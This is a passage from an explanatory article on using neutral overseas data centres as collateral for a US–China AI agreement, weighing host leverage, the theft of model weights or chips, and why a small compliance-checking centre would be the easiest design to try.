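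Brookings also warns that if much of America's AI industry came to depend on sites in another country, that country could use them as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and moving out would be expensive. Harack and colleagues think that a neutral data centre would give its host little power, especially if several countries had one. This is convincing for a small centre that only checks compliance, but less so for one that trains frontier models. A site works as collateral only if losing it would be damaging, and the host could use the threat of that loss as leverage. Using several hosts would limit what any one of them could demand, but they would have to act together to impose the full penalty.

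Theft is another risk. Brookings warns that spies or insiders could steal a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, or secretly tamper with the model. Some thieves might want only the hardware, and Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are small enough to smuggle. A developer could keep its best models at home, but then the chips abroad would matter less to it. Wiping the machines in an emergency would protect the models only if the owner acted before an intruder copied them.

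No government has yet posted money or chips to secure an AI agreement. A small neutral centre that only checks compliance would be the easiest of these designs to try, because it would hold few chips and could work without an internet connection. It would be worth too little to deter a serious breach. But it would require Washington and Beijing to agree on a host, inspect the same machines and settle what happens if one of them leaves, all of which they would need to do before either could trust the arrangement with a larger deposit.
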